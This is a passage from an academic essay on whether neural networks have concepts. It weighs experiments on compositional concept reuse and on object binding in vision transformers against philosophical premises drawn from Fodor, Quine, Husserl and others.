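Most of these arguments rest on premises that are hard to test, but experiments have addressed two of them. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned parts of Fodor's theory into tests for neural networks. In that theory, complex concepts are made of simpler ones, so the concept of a cat has a non-arbitrary relation to the concepts of ears and whiskers. Using a simple visual learning task, they tested whether a network's concepts were grounded in what the pictures show, whether they were modular (separable from one another), and whether the network could reuse them in new combinations. Several modern designs passed these tests.

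The remaining test was whether representing the parts causes the judgement about the whole, as Fodor's theory requires. In his theory, a system calls something a cat because it has represented the ears and whiskers. The results did not establish this, and Lovering and Pavlick leave the question open because settling it would take better methods for analyzing a network's internal states.

The study shows that, at least in a simple setting, networks behave as if they can recombine what they have learned. This bears on the premise that they can't, which matters for Camp's and Fodor's standards and for Boge's missing links. The study doesn't address Husserl's premise, because a system could pass the tests by reusing parts that were only very similar from one occasion to the next. And because the tests concern behaviour, Boge could say that the results show only that a proxy works in more tasks.

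*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Quine's point about objects by testing whether a transformer represents two patches of a picture as belonging to the same object. The probe takes two patch vectors and computes a score from how they match, much as self-attention does. Its accuracy reached over 90%. Because most pairs of patches in a busy scene belong to different things, a probe that always answered "different" would also do better than 50%, so the comparison between encoders is more informative than the accuracy itself. The ability was clear in DINO, CLIP and MAE, and markedly weaker in transformers trained on ImageNet labels. This makes sense, since predicting a single label per picture rarely requires a network to distinguish one dog from another.

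Li and colleagues also found that the information occupies a small number of directions and influences which patches attend to each other. Removing it made the encoders worse at later tasks and worked against their training objective. So the encoders use this information, rather than just containing it in a form that a probe can decode.

The result counts against the premise that a network trained on pictures can represent only that dog is present, without distinguishing one dog from another. The premise is more plausible for ordinary label-trained classifiers. But the probe's score measures how well two vectors match, so it may not behave like identity. It could group patch A with B and B with C, but not A with C, as in the example with the three angles. Grouping the patches of one picture also requires much less than recognizing the same dog the next day or counting dogs. And two patches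 can belong to the same object whatever the object is, so an encoder could group them perfectly without representing that the object is a dog.
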